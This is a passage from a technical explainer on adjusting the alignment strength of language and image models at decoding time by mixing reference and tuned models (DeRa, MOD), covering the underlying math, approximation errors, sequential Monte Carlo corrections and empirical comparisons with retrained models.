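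The models must also share a reference model if their product is to match the result of retraining one of the original models. If their references differ, the product is still well defined, but it is the optimum relative to a geometric mixture of those references. This applies to one of Shi and colleagues' experiments, which combined two 13-billion-parameter models with a 7-billion-parameter coding model. Either way, the models need the same tokenizer, because otherwise their logits refer to different tokens.

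#### Why the scale of the rewards matters

Even when strengths are equal, equally weighted objectives can differ in influence because their rewards can have different scales. Doubling a reward has the same effect as doubling its weight, although adding a constant to it has no effect. If one reward ranges from 0 to 1 and another from −10 to 10, the second will dominate an equally weighted sum.

Rewards learned from human choices have a common unit, because the Bradley–Terry model ties each difference in reward to a fixed probability of preference. The more labelers agree on which response is better, the larger the difference in reward. An equally weighted sum therefore favors the objective on which labelers agreed more, whether or not users care about it more.

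One remedy is to divide each reward by its standard deviation s_i over responses to the same prompt, which changes the exponent to w_i · β_i/(β' · s_i). This doesn't require the reward models or the values of β_i, because s_i is β_i times the standard deviation of log(π_i/π_ref), so β_i cancels. The probabilities that π_i and π_ref assign to a sample of responses are enough to estimate the remaining standard deviation. The strength β' is then in units of standard deviations.

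Liang and colleagues mix models instead of weighting rewards, citing differences in the rewards' scale, distribution and calibration. By the formula above, mixing alone does not solve the problem of scale. At the optimum, an exponent in the mixture has the same effect as a weight on the reward, so with equal exponents, a model tuned on a reward with a larger scale still has more influence. PRISM avoids this mainly because its training normalizes each reward within every group of sampled responses, subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. Methods that add rewards can do the same, and one of the methods that PRISM outperformed did.

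### Penalties other than the KL divergence

Some developers replace the KL penalty with another measure of distance. The usual one tends to concentrate probability on few responses, and Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Reverse KL*, extended DPO to other penalties partly to keep the responses more varied. They used f-divergences, which have the form

D_f(π, π_ref) = Σ π_ref(y|x) · f(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))

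for a convex function f with f(1) = 0. Choosing f(u) = u · log u gives the KL divergence in the training objective, which this literature calls the reverse KL divergence. The forward KL divergence swaps the two models.

At the optimum, moving a little probability from one response to another cannot improve the objective. The reward minus β times the slope of f must therefore be the same for every response, which gives

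r(x,y) = β · f′(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + constant

where f′ is the derivative of f. Wang and colleagues prove this for penalties whose f′ is invertible and has no value at zero. For the penalties in the table below, the slope falls without limit as a response's probability approaches zero, so the optimum never rules a response out completely.

Shi and colleagues carry the result over to several rewards. Weighting and adding the equations gives the slope at the new optimum, and inverting f′ gives the optimum itself:

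π_w = π_ref · (f′)⁻¹( Σ w_i · f′(π_i/π_ref) − Z )

Here Z is a number, different for each prompt, that makes the probabilities sum to one. For the reverse KL divergence, (f′)⁻¹ is an exponential function, so Z contributes only a common factor, which rescaling cancels. For other penalties, Z stays inside the formula. The total probability falls as Z rises, so bisection can find Z when there are few responses, but not when it would require summing over every possible text. MOD instead sets Z to zero.

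| Penalty | f(u) | f′(u) | Optimum for weights summing to one | Score with Z = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | u log u | log u + 1 | Π π_i^w_i, rescaled | Π π_i^w_i |
| Forward KL | −log u | −1/u | π_ref / (Z + Σ w_i π_ref/π_i) | 1 / Σ (w_i/π_i) |
| Jensen–Shannon | u log u − (u+1) log((u+1)/2) | log(2u/(1+u)) | π_ref / (e^Z · Π (1 + π_ref/π_i)^w_i − 1) | π_ref / (Π (1 + π_ref/π_i)^w_i − 1) |
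| α-divergence, 0 < α < 1 | (u^(1−α) − (1−α)u − α) / (α(α−1)) | (1 − u^(−α))/α | π_ref · (αZ + Σ w_i (π_ref/π_i)^α)^(−1/α) | (Σ w_i π_i^(−α))^(−1/α) |

(For the α-divergence, Shi and colleagues print f with the opposite sign, which would make it concave. The version here is that of Wang and colleagues.)

Which row to use depends on how the models were tuned, because f′ recovers the reward only for the penalty used in training. The score is a weighted geometric mean for the reverse KL divergence, a weighted harmonic mean for the forward KL divergence, and something in between for the α-divergences. The closer the score is to a harmonic mean, the more a single low probability lowers it. At equal weights, the rescaled scores give "spray" a probability of 0.162 with reverse KL, 0.099 with α = 0.5 and 0.072 with forward KL.

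The formula also yields the arithmetic average, which gave 0.310, when the divergence is chi-squared, with f(u) = (u−1)². But that penalty has a finite slope at zero, so it fails the condition above.

### What the chosen response maximizes

With Z set to zero, the scores for most penalties are no longer proportional to the optimal probabilities. Shi and colleagues therefore justify MOD in another way. They consider the single response y\* with the highest score

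π_ref(y|x) · (f′)⁻¹( Σ w_i · f′(π_i(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) )

and prove that, for some threshold C, it is the likeliest response under the reference model among all those whose combined reward is at least C. In other words, y\* is the most natural response that is good enough. They derive this with the Legendre transform, a tool from convex optimization that pairs a convex function with another one whose derivative is (f′)⁻¹.

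The proof relies on the second factor of the score, which depends on the response only through its combined reward and rises with it. Let C be the combined reward of y\*. Suppose some other response had a combined reward of at least C and were likelier under the reference model. The first factor of its score would be higher than that of y\*, and the second would be no lower. Its score would then exceed that of y\*, which contradicts the choice of y\* as the highest-scoring response.

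The threshold C thus comes from the chosen response, and a user can't set it in advance. The theorem guarantees only that any response more likely than y\* has a lower reward. Many responses can meet that standard, and all three do in the example with helpfulness as the only objective, because each response with a higher reward is also less likely. The rule picks the response with reward 0 when β = 10, the one with reward 1 when β = 1 and the one with reward 2 when β = 0.5, and the theorem holds each time with a different C. It would also hold if the second factor were any other positive, increasing function of the reward. So the theorem shows that dropping Z doesn't lead to a needlessly bad choice, but it doesn't show that the choice strikes the balance the user asked for. For the reverse KL divergence, the closed form does connect the choice to that balance, because y\* is then the most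 probable response under the exact optimum.

The theorem concerns a single best response, not a distribution to sample from. Shi and colleagues state that MOD yields no sampling policy, so they could not measure its KL divergence from the reference model and show example responses instead. With the reverse KL divergence, however, the softmax of the combined logits is a distribution over the next token, and software can sample from it as DeRa does.

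### Greedy decoding and beam search

Finding the best response would still mean searching all possible texts. The simplest substitute is greedy decoding, which runs every tuned model at each step and appends the token with the highest score.

The score uses each model's probability for the whole text, including the new token. With the reverse KL divergence, the probability of the earlier text doesn't affect the choice of token because it contributes the same factor to every candidate's score. Only Σ w_i · h_i matters, and no softmax is necessary. With the other penalties, the earlier text's probability doesn't cancel. Under the forward KL score, if one model assigns the text so far a probability thousands of times lower than the other does, its term dominates the sum and determines the next token almost regardless of the weights.

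Greedy decoding also makes the chosen token change abruptly as the weights vary. In the wasps' nest example, it chooses "call" if the weight on helpfulness is below about 0.02, "spray" if it is above about 0.86, and "wait" everywhere in between. A long response has many steps that switch at different weights, so its overall character can still change gradually, but a short answer may stay the same over a wide range of weights.

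Picking the highest-scoring token at each step can also lead to a worse response. Suppose that after "wait" the two models disagree about the next token: one gives "until" a probability of 0.9 and "for" 0.1, and the other gives the reverse. With equal weights, either token multiplies the score by √(0.9 · 0.1) = 0.3. After "call", both models give "a" a probability of 0.95. The scores of the two-token continuations are then 0.410 · 0.3 ≈ 0.12 for "wait until" and 0.158 · 0.95 ≈ 0.15 for "call a". Greedy decoding misses "call a" because it picks "wait" first.

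Beam search reduces this problem by keeping several partial responses, K of them, instead of one. Shi and colleagues' procedure works as follows:

1. Extend each of the K partial responses by every token in the vocabulary.
2. Compute the score of each extended text from its full probability under every model.
3. Keep the K texts with the highest scores and drop the rest.
4. Set aside any text that has ended or reached the maximum length, and continue with the others.
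5. When none remain, return the finished text with the highest score.

With K = 1 this is greedy decoding, and with K = 2 it finds "call a" in the example. A larger K searches more widely but requires more computation and still doesn't guarantee the best response.

The shortcut with raw logits fails in beam search because the search compares texts with different beginnings, which have different softmax denominators. The software has to add up each model's log-probabilities instead. It also should not rescale the mixture at each token. In the example, rescaling would turn the two scores of 0.3 after "wait" into probabilities of 0.5, hiding the disagreement that made "wait" the worse start.

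## When do these formulas stop being exact?

The DeRa and MOD formulas are exact for whole responses, but the software mixes the models one token at a time. The formulas also assume that each tuned model is optimal for its reward and that training used a KL penalty or another penalty with the right properties. Real systems depart from each of these assumptions to some degree.

### Mixing one token at a time

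Suppose part of a response already exists and v is a possible next token. Under the exact mixture, the probability of v is the total probability of all the complete responses that continue with v. Each of these consists of the existing text, v and some continuation z. A model's probability for a response is a product over its tokens, so the mixture's formula splits into one factor for each part. The factor for the existing text is the same for every v and cancels. The exact probability of v is therefore proportional to

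π_ref(v) · (π_aligned(v) / π_ref(v))^λ · F(v)

where

F(v) = Σ π_ref(z) · (π_aligned(z) / π_ref(z))^λ

The sum runs over all continuations z, and every probability is conditional on the text before it. DeRa keeps the first two factors and drops F(v), because calculating it would mean going through every possible continuation.

F(v) sums the probabilities of all continuations under the reference model at λ = 0 and under the aligned model at λ = 1, so it equals 1 in both cases. At other values, it depends on how much tuning changed the text that follows v. If tuning changed nothing after v, F(v) is 1 for every λ. Otherwise, it is below 1 for λ between 0 and 1, and above 1 for λ greater than 1. DeRa is exact when F(v) is the same for every token, because a common factor cancels. It is inexact when tuning changed what follows one token more than what follows another.

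In a small example, each response has two tokens, A or B followed by C or D. The reference model gives the four responses equal probabilities, and exp(r/β) is 9 for AC, 1 for AD, and 5 for both BC and BD.

| Response | exp(r/β) | Aligned model | Exact mixture, λ = 2 | Token by token, λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AC | 9 | 0.45 | 0.614 | 0.494 |
| AD | 1 | 0.05 | 0.008 | 0.006 |
| BC | 5 | 0.25 | 0.189 | 0.250 |
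| BD | 5 | 0.25 | 0.189 | 0.250 |

The aligned model starts with A half the time, as the reference model does. Tuning didn't change the first token's probabilities, so DeRa doesn't change them either, whatever the value of λ. But squaring the factors 9, 1, 5 and 5 gives 81, 1, 25 and 25, so the responses that start with A have 82 of 132, or 62%. The formula for F gives the same result. After A, the aligned model chooses C with probability 0.9 and D with probability 0.1, so F(A) = 0.5 · 1.8² + 0.5 · 0.2² = 1.64, while F(B) = 1, and 1.64/2.64 is 62%.

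A becomes the better first token because it leads to the best response, and a model with a weaker penalty can nearly always continue with C. The exact share of A is 47% at λ = 0.5, 90% at λ = 5 and 99% at λ = 10, while the token-by-token share stays at 50%. The error is therefore small for interpolation and grows with extrapolation. The second token's probabilities are always exact, because nothing comes after it and there is no F to drop.

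MOD drops a similar factor, the sum over continuations of Π π_i(z)^w_i. When the weights are positive and sum to one, this factor is at most 1, and it is smallest where the tuned models' predictions for the continuation differ most. In the wasps' nest example, the two models' predictions differed after "wait", so the factor there is 0.6 or less, and MOD samples "wait" too often compared with a token after which the predictions match.

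Small differences can compound in longer responses. If each later token multiplies F by 1.01 after one word and by 1.00 after another, the two values of F differ by a factor of 7.3 after 200 tokens. A retrained model also generates one token at a time, but its training rewards whole responses. This makes a token more probable if it tends to lead to good endings, so the model's next-token probabilities in effect already include F.

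Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*, give an example with real text. They ran GPT-2 on two prompts, "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is", and multiplied the predictions to find people who fit both. They scored 200 generated completions both by multiplying and rescaling at every token and by multiplying the probabilities of the complete texts. Token-by-token scoring gave relatively too much probability to "a great guy" and too little to "Carl Sagan". Both prompts make "a" a likely next word, and rescaling at each step ignores how much the prompts disagree about what follows it.

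As a check, they scored the same completions with the prompt "My favorite physicist and author is". The whole-text scores correlated with this check at 0.958, while the token-by-token scores correlated at 0.090, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Predictions usually differ far more between two prompts about different professions than between a model and its tuned version, so the error with DeRa should be smaller.

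### Correcting the error with sequential Monte Carlo

The token-by-token rule divides by a sum C at every step so that the probabilities add up to one. This division is where the information about later disagreement gets lost. Sequential Monte Carlo, a standard statistical method for sampling from distributions that are too large to compute, keeps a record of these sums. Chan and colleagues apply it to mixtures of language models. For a mixture like DeRa's it would work like this:

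1. Start several copies of the response, called particles, each with a weight of 1.
2. Extend each particle by a token drawn from the usual mixture, and multiply its weight by the sum C from that step.
3. When a few particles hold most of the weight, draw a new set from the old one in proportion to the weights, so that heavy particles get copied and light ones disappear. Give all the new particles equal weights.
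4. When every particle has finished, pick one at random in proportion to the weights.

In the example with A and B, C is 1 at the first step. At the second step it is 1.64 for particles that began with A and 1 for those that began with B. These are the missing values of F, applied one step late as a correction to the weights. With a single particle the weight has no effect, and the result starts with A 50% of the time. This rises to 56% with two particles and 61% with ten, and approaches the exact 62% as the number of particles grows.

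#### Does the correction improve the answers?

Chan and colleagues tested the method with Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 and Phi-4, in sizes from 7 to 14 billion parameters. In most tests they combined two prompts for the same model, with equal weights and ten particles. They used 100 questions from each of five benchmarks and repeated every run with five random seeds. They measured accuracy as the share of the particles' total weight that belongs to correct answers. The table compares the better prompt alone with the product of both.

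| Task | Llama | Qwen | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting words | 37.1 → 41.2 | 13.6 → 15.8 | 26.2 → 28.5 |
| Writing database queries | 36.9 → 41.9 | 54.5 → 56.2 | 36.4 → 35.7 |
| Producing valid JSON | 86.1 → 88.9 | 95.9 → 95.5 | 87.8 → 87.1 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 73.6 → 78.1 | 84.8 → 77.2 | 15.4 → 33.1 |
| Multiple choice (MMLU) | 58.3 → 54.5 | 73.3 → 72.8 | 77.2 → 75.3 |

The product did better in eight of the fifteen cases, but that comparison mixes the benefit of combining prompts with the benefit of doing it exactly. Phi's results on sorting words separate the two. The uncorrected product scored 26.2%, no higher than the better prompt alone, and the correction raised it to 28.5%. The 95% confidence intervals of the two products, ±1.6 and ±1.1 points, overlap slightly. More generally, the product's accuracy tended to rise with the first few particles and then level off at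 about ten.

Copying and dropping particles contributed little. In a test with a related rule, which takes the lower of the two probabilities instead of their product, accuracy was almost the same without this step. Most of the improvement therefore came from the weights. The simpler procedure of generating ten complete responses independently and picking one according to its weight might do nearly as well on short answers like these.

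The correction takes time. On the JSON task, Llama took 0.33 seconds per question on its own, 1.93 seconds with token-by-token mixing, 4.62 seconds with ten particles and 19.54 seconds with 75. Running a model twice should only double the time, so much of the increase from 0.33 to 1.93 seconds probably comes from the implementation. Combining models with different tokenizers is much slower because the software has to work with single bytes of text, and it took 76 to 155 seconds per question with ten particles.

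Chan and colleagues didn't test mixtures of a reference model and its aligned version, or λ above 1. The method applies to both, but λ above 1 is likely to be harder because the sum C then has no upper limit, whereas it never exceeds 1 for λ between 0 and 1. With the earlier logits for "good", "promising" and "stellar", one step multiplies a particle's weight by 2.3 at λ = 2 and by about 475 at λ = 5. After a few such steps, one particle can hold nearly all the weight, and the other nine contribute almost nothing. The correction is therefore least reliable at large λ, where the error it is meant to fix is also largest.

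### When the trained models are not the optimum

Even an exact whole-response mixture is only as good as the models in it. Shi and colleagues prove a limit on how much their imperfections can cost. Let p_i be the true optimum for reward r_i at strength β, and let π_i be the model that training actually produced. The theorem makes two assumptions:

- For every prompt and response, log π_i and log p_i differ by at most L.
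- The divergences KL(π_ref ‖ π_i) and KL(π_ref ‖ p_i) are at most C for every prompt. (This C is a new constant, unrelated to the sums above.)

For positive weights that sum to one, the mixture of the trained models then satisfies

V\* − V ≤ 2 · exp(C) · L

The left side is the KL divergence of the mixture from the true optimum for the weighted reward. Multiplying it by β gives the shortfall in the training objective, in units of reward. If every model is perfect, L is zero and so is the shortfall. If training halves all the errors, the bound halves.

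#### The factor exp(C)

C bounds KL(π_ref ‖ π), which becomes very large when the tuned model almost never gives a response that the reference model gives often. Shi and colleagues describe C as a small constant because the KL penalty and early stopping keep a tuned model near its reference, but the penalty limits the divergence in the opposite direction, KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The earlier example with three responses shows how much the two directions of the divergence can differ. At β = 1, the divergence that C must bound is 0.27, and exp(C) is only 1.3. At β = 0.1, the optimum almost never gives the response with reward 0, which the reference model gives 60% of the time. The divergence in the penalty is then 2.30, but the one in the theorem is 12.7, and exp(C) is more than 300,000. Long responses also raise C, because the divergences of the individual tokens add up. An average of 0.05 per token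 over 200 tokens gives 10, and exp(10) is about 22,000. The bound is therefore of little use for strongly tuned models or long texts.

However, the assumptions as stated allow a better bound. Before rescaling, the logarithm of the mixture is a weighted average of the models' logarithms, so this logarithm is off by at most L for any response. The sum used for rescaling is then off by a factor of at most exp(L), which adds at most another L to the error. The final log-probability is therefore off by at most 2L for every response, so the divergence is at most 2L, without exp(C). The longer proof depends only on certain averages of the errors, so it would still be useful to someone who could bound those averages but not the worst-case error.

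The short argument also covers cases outside the theorem. With negative weights, the errors grow with the sum of the weights' absolute values. Weights of 5 and −4, which Shi and colleagues tried in their harmlessness experiment, give a bound of 18L instead of 2L. For DeRa with positive λ, the reference model has no error and the aligned model's error is multiplied by λ, so the divergence is at most 2λL. The shortfall in the objective at the new strength is β/λ times the divergence, or at most 2βL for any λ. This bound doesn't grow with extrapolation, but the objective at a small β counts mainly reward, so text can move a long way from what a retrained model would write without losing much reward. The objective also has no term for the loss of quality when the reward is wrong.

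Nobody can measure L for a real language model, because the optimum p_i is unknown and L depends on the single worst response. L also grows with response length. An error of 0.02 in each token's log-probability, always in the same direction, adds up to 4 over 200 tokens, so the model's probability for the whole response is off by a factor of about 55. Even the better bound is therefore mainly a reassurance that good models give good mixtures. The bound also applies only to the exact whole-response mixture. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that decoding token by token may perform worse, and how closely adjusted models match retrained ones has to be measured experimentally.

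### Training without a suitable penalty

Combining models works because their probabilities contain the rewards. As before, this requires an f with no finite slope at zero, so that the optimum never rules out a response. Shi and colleagues call such an f a barrier function. The f for the KL divergence is a barrier function, but those for the chi-squared divergence and the total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions) aren't.

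They prove that without a barrier function, any rule that uses only the reference model, the tuned models and the weights can produce a result arbitrarily worse than another available model. This holds for rules that mix predictions and for rules that average parameters. For some choice of rewards, the gap can exceed any given amount as long as there are at least two objectives and four possible responses, whether results are measured by the average weighted reward or by that reward minus the penalty.

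Their example has no penalty at all. There are two objectives with equal weights, and the rewards could be either of two sets:

| Response | r₁ | r₂ | Equal-weight reward, first set | Equal-weight reward, second set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 or ½ | 0 or ½ | 0 | ½ |
| 4 | ½ or 0 | ½ or 0 | ½ | 0 |

In both sets, a model tuned only for r₁ always gives response 1 and a model tuned only for r₂ always gives response 2. The best compromise is response 4 in the first set and response 3 in the second. But the tuned models are the same in both sets, so any rule for combining them must produce the same output distribution for both. In one of the sets, it therefore gives the best response at most half the time and earns at most ¼ instead of ½. MOD doesn't return an answer, because each response has zero probability under at least one of the models,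 so all the products are zero.

The problem disappears with a KL penalty at β = 1 and a reference model that gives every response the same probability. In the first set, both tuned models then give response 4 a probability of 0.287 and response 3 a probability of 0.174. Their equal-weight product gives response 4 a probability of 0.355 and the others 0.215 each. This distribution is the exact optimum for the combined reward.

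In practice, this protection fades as β falls. At β = 0.05, the model tuned for r₁ should give response 4 a probability of about 1 in 22,000 and response 3 about 1 in 500 million. The difference still exists in theory, but a training run that samples a million responses will probably never produce response 3 once the model is near its optimum, so nothing corrects errors in that response's probability. A very weak penalty can therefore leave a developer in nearly the same position as no penalty.

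The theorem describes the worst case, so it doesn't mean that combining such models usually fails. Models with similar objectives may still combine well, although nothing guarantees it.

#### What λ means when β is zero

A developer can also tune a model without any penalty. Then β is zero, and so is β/λ for any positive λ, so changing λ doesn't change the regularization strength. There is no retrained model with a matching penalty to compare against the result.

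If training without a penalty reached the optimum, λ would be useless for adjusting alignment strength. In the example with three responses, the tuned model would always give the one with reward 2. The other two would have zero probability, and zero raised to any positive power is still zero, so the mixture would be the same at λ = 0.1 as at λ = 1.

Real training stops earlier and leaves some probability on the other responses. Suppose it moves the probabilities for rewards 0, 1 and 2 from 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 in the reference model to 0.01, 0.04 and 0.95. At λ = 0.5 the mixture gives 0.16, 0.22 and 0.62, so λ does weaken the effect of tuning. Any tuned model is the optimum for some implied reward, so the mixture is also an exact optimum for log(π_tuned/π_ref) at strength 1/λ.

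However, the implied reward may not match the real one. In this case, tuning multiplied the odds of reward 1 against reward 0 by 8, and the odds of reward 2 against reward 1 by 71. Each step adds the same amount of reward, so at a KL-regularized optimum both factors would equal exp(1/β). Raising 8 and 71 to the power λ can't make them equal unless λ is 0, so for this model no other λ gives the optimum for the real reward at any strength. In such a case, λ controls how much of the tuning to apply, and the developer has to test each setting to find out what it does.

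The same comparison can check any tuned model when the reward is known. If the model is optimal for a KL penalty, plotting log(π_tuned/π_ref) against the reward for several responses to one prompt gives a straight line with slope 1/β. If the points scatter or follow a curve, β/λ only roughly describes DeRa's output, even if the developer trained with a penalty.

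## Does the adjusted model behave like a retrained one?

The direct test is to train another model at strength β/λ and compare it with the adjusted model. Few researchers have done this because it requires the training runs that DeRa is meant to avoid. Liu and colleagues did it for two summarization tasks, and Manujith and colleagues did it for image generators. The adjusted and retrained models mostly scored alike when λ was below 1. Above 1, whether they match depends on the metric and on how thoroughly the models were trained.

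### A reward for length

Liu and colleagues first tested DeRa on a task with an exactly defined reward. They fine-tuned T5-small, a model with about 60 million parameters, to summarize news articles from the XSum dataset, then tuned it with PPO at β = 0.1. The reward was 0 for summaries of 40 to 50 tokens and −1 for all others. They also trained models at other alignment strengths and compared each one with DeRa at the matching λ.

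The average reward rose with λ for both the adjusted and retrained models, and stayed close between them at each setting. Their distributions of summary lengths were also similar. This is stronger evidence than matching average rewards, because two models could fall outside the length range equally often even if one wrote summaries that were too short and the other wrote ones that were too long.

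Meanwhile, the summaries got worse. As λ rose, both the retrained and the adjusted models won less often against the reference model, as judged by PaLM 2, a large Google model. The reward depends only on length, so a model could earn it by copying the article and cutting it off after 45 tokens. DeRa reproduced this over-optimization along with the gain in reward, as an accurate approximation of retraining should.

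A known reward also allows a comparison with the theoretical optimum. Because this reward has only two values, tuning at strength β/λ should multiply the odds of an acceptable length by exp(λ/β), which here is exp(10λ). Suppose the reference model produces an acceptable length 20% of the time for some article. Tuning should then raise this to about 40% at λ = 0.1, 97% at λ = 0.5 and 99.98% at λ = 1, so almost all of the improvement should come before λ reaches 1. Liu and colleagues compared their mixtures with retrained models, not with this curve. Their result is evidence that the mixtures and the retrained models agree, but both could still fall short of the optimum.

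The task probably also suits token-by-token mixing, because length depends on when the model ends its text, and tuning can control that largely through the probability of a single token.

### Summaries of Reddit posts

The second test used a learned reward. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned T5-Large (about 770 million parameters) on the Reddit summaries that Stiennon and colleagues collected, and trained another T5-Large as the reward model. They tuned the summarizer at β = 0.1 with a basic policy-gradient method, a simpler relative of PPO. They then set λ to 0.5, 2/3, 1, 2, 5 and 10, corresponding to β values from 0.2 down to 0.01, and trained separate models for comparison.

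Each model summarized 1,000 posts from the test set. PaLM 2 was given two summaries of the same post, in random order, and picked the better one. A model's win rate is the share of these comparisons that it wins. Liu and colleagues measured the win rates of the adjusted and retrained models against the reference model and the original aligned model. They also compared the adjusted models directly with the retrained ones.

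DeRa's win rates agreed well with those of the retrained models, even for λ above 1. They suggested that β = 0.1 had held the model too close to the reference, and the models retrained with a weaker penalty did produce better summaries. With 1,000 comparisons, a win rate near 50% has a 95% margin of error of about 3 percentage points, so the test could not have detected small differences.

They repeated the experiment with DPO, again at β = 0.1. The adjusted and retrained models' win rates were correlated, but now a λ below 1 did better, so the original penalty had been too weak. The same β was too large for one training method and too small for the other on the same task, which is a good reason to test several strengths instead of copying a value from someone else's experiment.

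### Why another measure disagreed

Liu and colleagues also compared the policy-gradient models by their pairwise accuracy, using pairs of existing summaries in which people had marked the one they preferred. A model's pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which it gives the preferred summary the higher average log-probability per token.

The adjusted and retrained models had similar accuracies for small λ, but the gap widened as λ grew. According to the paper's appendix, DeRa is no longer a good approximation at these larger values. However, the win rates reported in the main text show high agreement at the same values of λ.

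Both can be true because the win rate depends on what a model usually writes, while pairwise accuracy depends on the probabilities it gives to summaries it might never write. Suppose two summaries have 20 tokens each, and a retrained model gives the preferred one an average log-probability of −2.0 and the other −2.1. One rare token in the preferred summary has a probability of 1 in 1,000 under the retrained model but 1 in 20,000 under the mixture, and the two models give every other token the same probability. The mixture's average for the preferred summary is then 0.15 lower, at −2.15, so it ranks the pair incorrectly. Someone reading summaries written by the two models would hardly notice the difference, because both almost never choose that token.

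Extrapolation makes such differences likely because it multiplies the errors in the aligned model's logits. At λ = 5, a logit that is too low by 0.6 is enough to produce this difference. A logit that is too high is easier to notice, because it can make a rare word common. The good win rates suggest that this did not happen often enough to spoil the summaries.

Two models with the same win rate can also write differently. Both could beat the reference model 60% of the time, one with terse summaries and the other with chatty ones. Liu and colleagues expected only a correlation between the performance of the adjusted and retrained models, not a perfect match. A correlation is enough for finding a promising β.

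It may not be enough for methods that use the mixture's probabilities directly. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) uses DeRa's formula during training to estimate the probabilities that models with a slightly smaller or larger β would give. This lets β vary between training examples. These small changes keep λ near 1, where the formula is most reliable. With λ = 5, the same approach would rely on the kind of probability that DeRa got wrong.

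### Larger chat models

Zhu and colleagues later applied DeRa to four chat models. They fine-tuned each base model on conversations, tuned it with DPO on the UltraFeedback preference dataset, and then combined the versions from before and after DPO at λ = 2. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct judged the answers. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard measure how often the judge prefers a model's answer to a fixed baseline model's. The length-controlled version of AlpacaEval 2 corrects for judges' tendency to prefer longer answers. MT-Bench grades answers from 1 to 10, and the table shows the first-turn grade.

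| Model | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.16 → 28.63 | 15.02 → 25.68 | 26.20 → 36.30 | 7.66 → 7.74 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 25.20 → 36.53 | 20.92 → 34.73 | 45.50 → 58.00 | 8.21 → 8.59 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 11.44 → 4.50 | 10.47 → 4.97 | 11.60 → 19.80 | 6.98 → 6.30 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 8.38 → 4.50 | 8.36 → 4.97 | 15.60 → 9.90 | 7.49 → 7.09 |

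In each cell, the first number is for the aligned model and the second is for DeRa at λ = 2. The two larger models improved on every benchmark. The smaller two appear to have lost more than 40% of their length-controlled AlpacaEval score, but their adjusted scores are identical to each other to two decimal places, both length-controlled and raw. Such a close match is very unlikely to occur by chance, so one pair of numbers is probably a copying error.

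The Llama row is more suspicious because its AlpacaEval score fell by more than half while its Arena-Hard score rose by 8 points. The smaller Qwen model got worse on everything. Zhu and colleagues also tested a version of the method that tunes only one added layer. With that version at λ = 2, the 3-billion-parameter Llama scored 21.80 on Arena-Hard, close to DeRa's 19.80, but 12.01 on length-controlled AlpacaEval. DeRa's true AlpacaEval score may therefore be nearer 12 than 4.5. But the MT-Bench grade also fell, so a real decline is still possible. Unless the figures are confirmed, only the smaller Qwen model is reasonable evidence that λ = 2 can do harm.

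#### A comparison with retraining

These scores measure quality, not how closely the adjusted model matches a retrained one. Zhu and colleagues don't compare the two directly, but their results for Qwen2.5-7B at different training settings let us do so. The aligned model's scores match those of a run at β = 0.01, so λ = 2 should imitate a model trained at β = 0.005. They trained one at that setting with the same learning rate.

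| Qwen2.5-7B | β | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned model | 0.01 | 25.20 | 45.50 | 8.21 |
| Retrained model | 0.005 | 26.94 | 46.70 | 8.45 |
| DeRa, λ = 2 | 0.005 | 36.53 | 58.00 | 8.59 |

Retraining raised the AlpacaEval score by 1.7 points, while DeRa raised it by 11.3, so the adjusted model did not closely approximate the retrained one.

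A likely reason is that training stopped well short of the optimum, since each run made only one pass through the data at a low learning rate. Suppose that, for some response, the optimal value of log(π/π_ref) is 2 at β = 0.01 and 4 at β = 0.005, but both runs stop at about 0.5. The two trained models are then nearly the same. To approximate β = 0.005, DeRa doubles the change that training made at β = 0.01, from 0.5 to 1. The result differs from the retrained model but is closer to the optimum for β = 0.005.

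The other runs fit this explanation, since the learning rate mattered far more than β. With a learning rate ten times higher, the model trained at β = 0.005 scored only 6.09 on AlpacaEval. In their DPO test, Liu and colleagues trained for 20,000 steps of 64 examples each, or 1.28 million examples. That may have brought the models closer to their optima, making the adjusted and retrained models more alike.

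"A model retrained at β/λ" can mean either the theoretical optimum at that strength or the model that a particular training procedure produces. DeRa's derivation concerns the optimum, so a developer who uses DeRa to choose a β and then retrains briefly may not get the improvement that DeRa predicted.

### Image generators

The most systematic comparison with retrained models comes from Manujith and colleagues (ICLR 2026), who worked with diffusion models, the step-by-step image generators described earlier. At each step, the model predicts the mean μ of a Gaussian distribution, and the software draws the next, slightly cleaner image from that distribution.

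The geometric mixture of two Gaussians is easy to compute. Apart from a constant, the logarithm of a Gaussian density is −(x − μ)²/(2σ²), where σ² is the variance. Raising the two densities to the powers 1−λ and λ and multiplying them therefore gives a weighted sum of two squares in the exponent. Completing the square shows that the result is another Gaussian, with

1/σ² = (1−λ)/σ_ref² + λ/σ_aligned²

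μ = σ² · ((1−λ) · μ_ref/σ_ref² + λ · μ_aligned/σ_aligned²)

If the two variances are equal, the variance stays the same and the means are combined exactly as DeRa combines logits, giving (1−λ) · μ_ref + λ · μ_aligned. If the reference model predicts a brightness of 0.2 for some point and the aligned model predicts 0.6, λ = 0.5 gives 0.4. Like DeRa, the method mixes the models at each step instead of mixing the finished result, so it is an approximation even when both models are optimal.

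Manujith and colleagues tuned the image generator SDXL with a version of DPO for diffusion models at six strengths (β): 500, 1,000, 2,000, 5,000, 8,000 and 10,000. These values aren't comparable with the 0.1 used in the text experiments, because β depends on the scale of the training signal. They used each model to imitate the other five, which gave 15 cases with λ below 1 and 15 with λ above 1. They generated images for 500 prompts and scored them with three automatic measures. PickScore and HPS v2 are reward models trained on people's choices between images, and CLIP measures how well an image matches its prompt.

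| Measure | Average error, λ below 1 | Average error, λ above 1 |
|---|---|---|
| PickScore | 0.15% | 2.13% |
| HPS v2 | 0.26% | 1.39% |
| CLIP | 0.43% | 1.34% |

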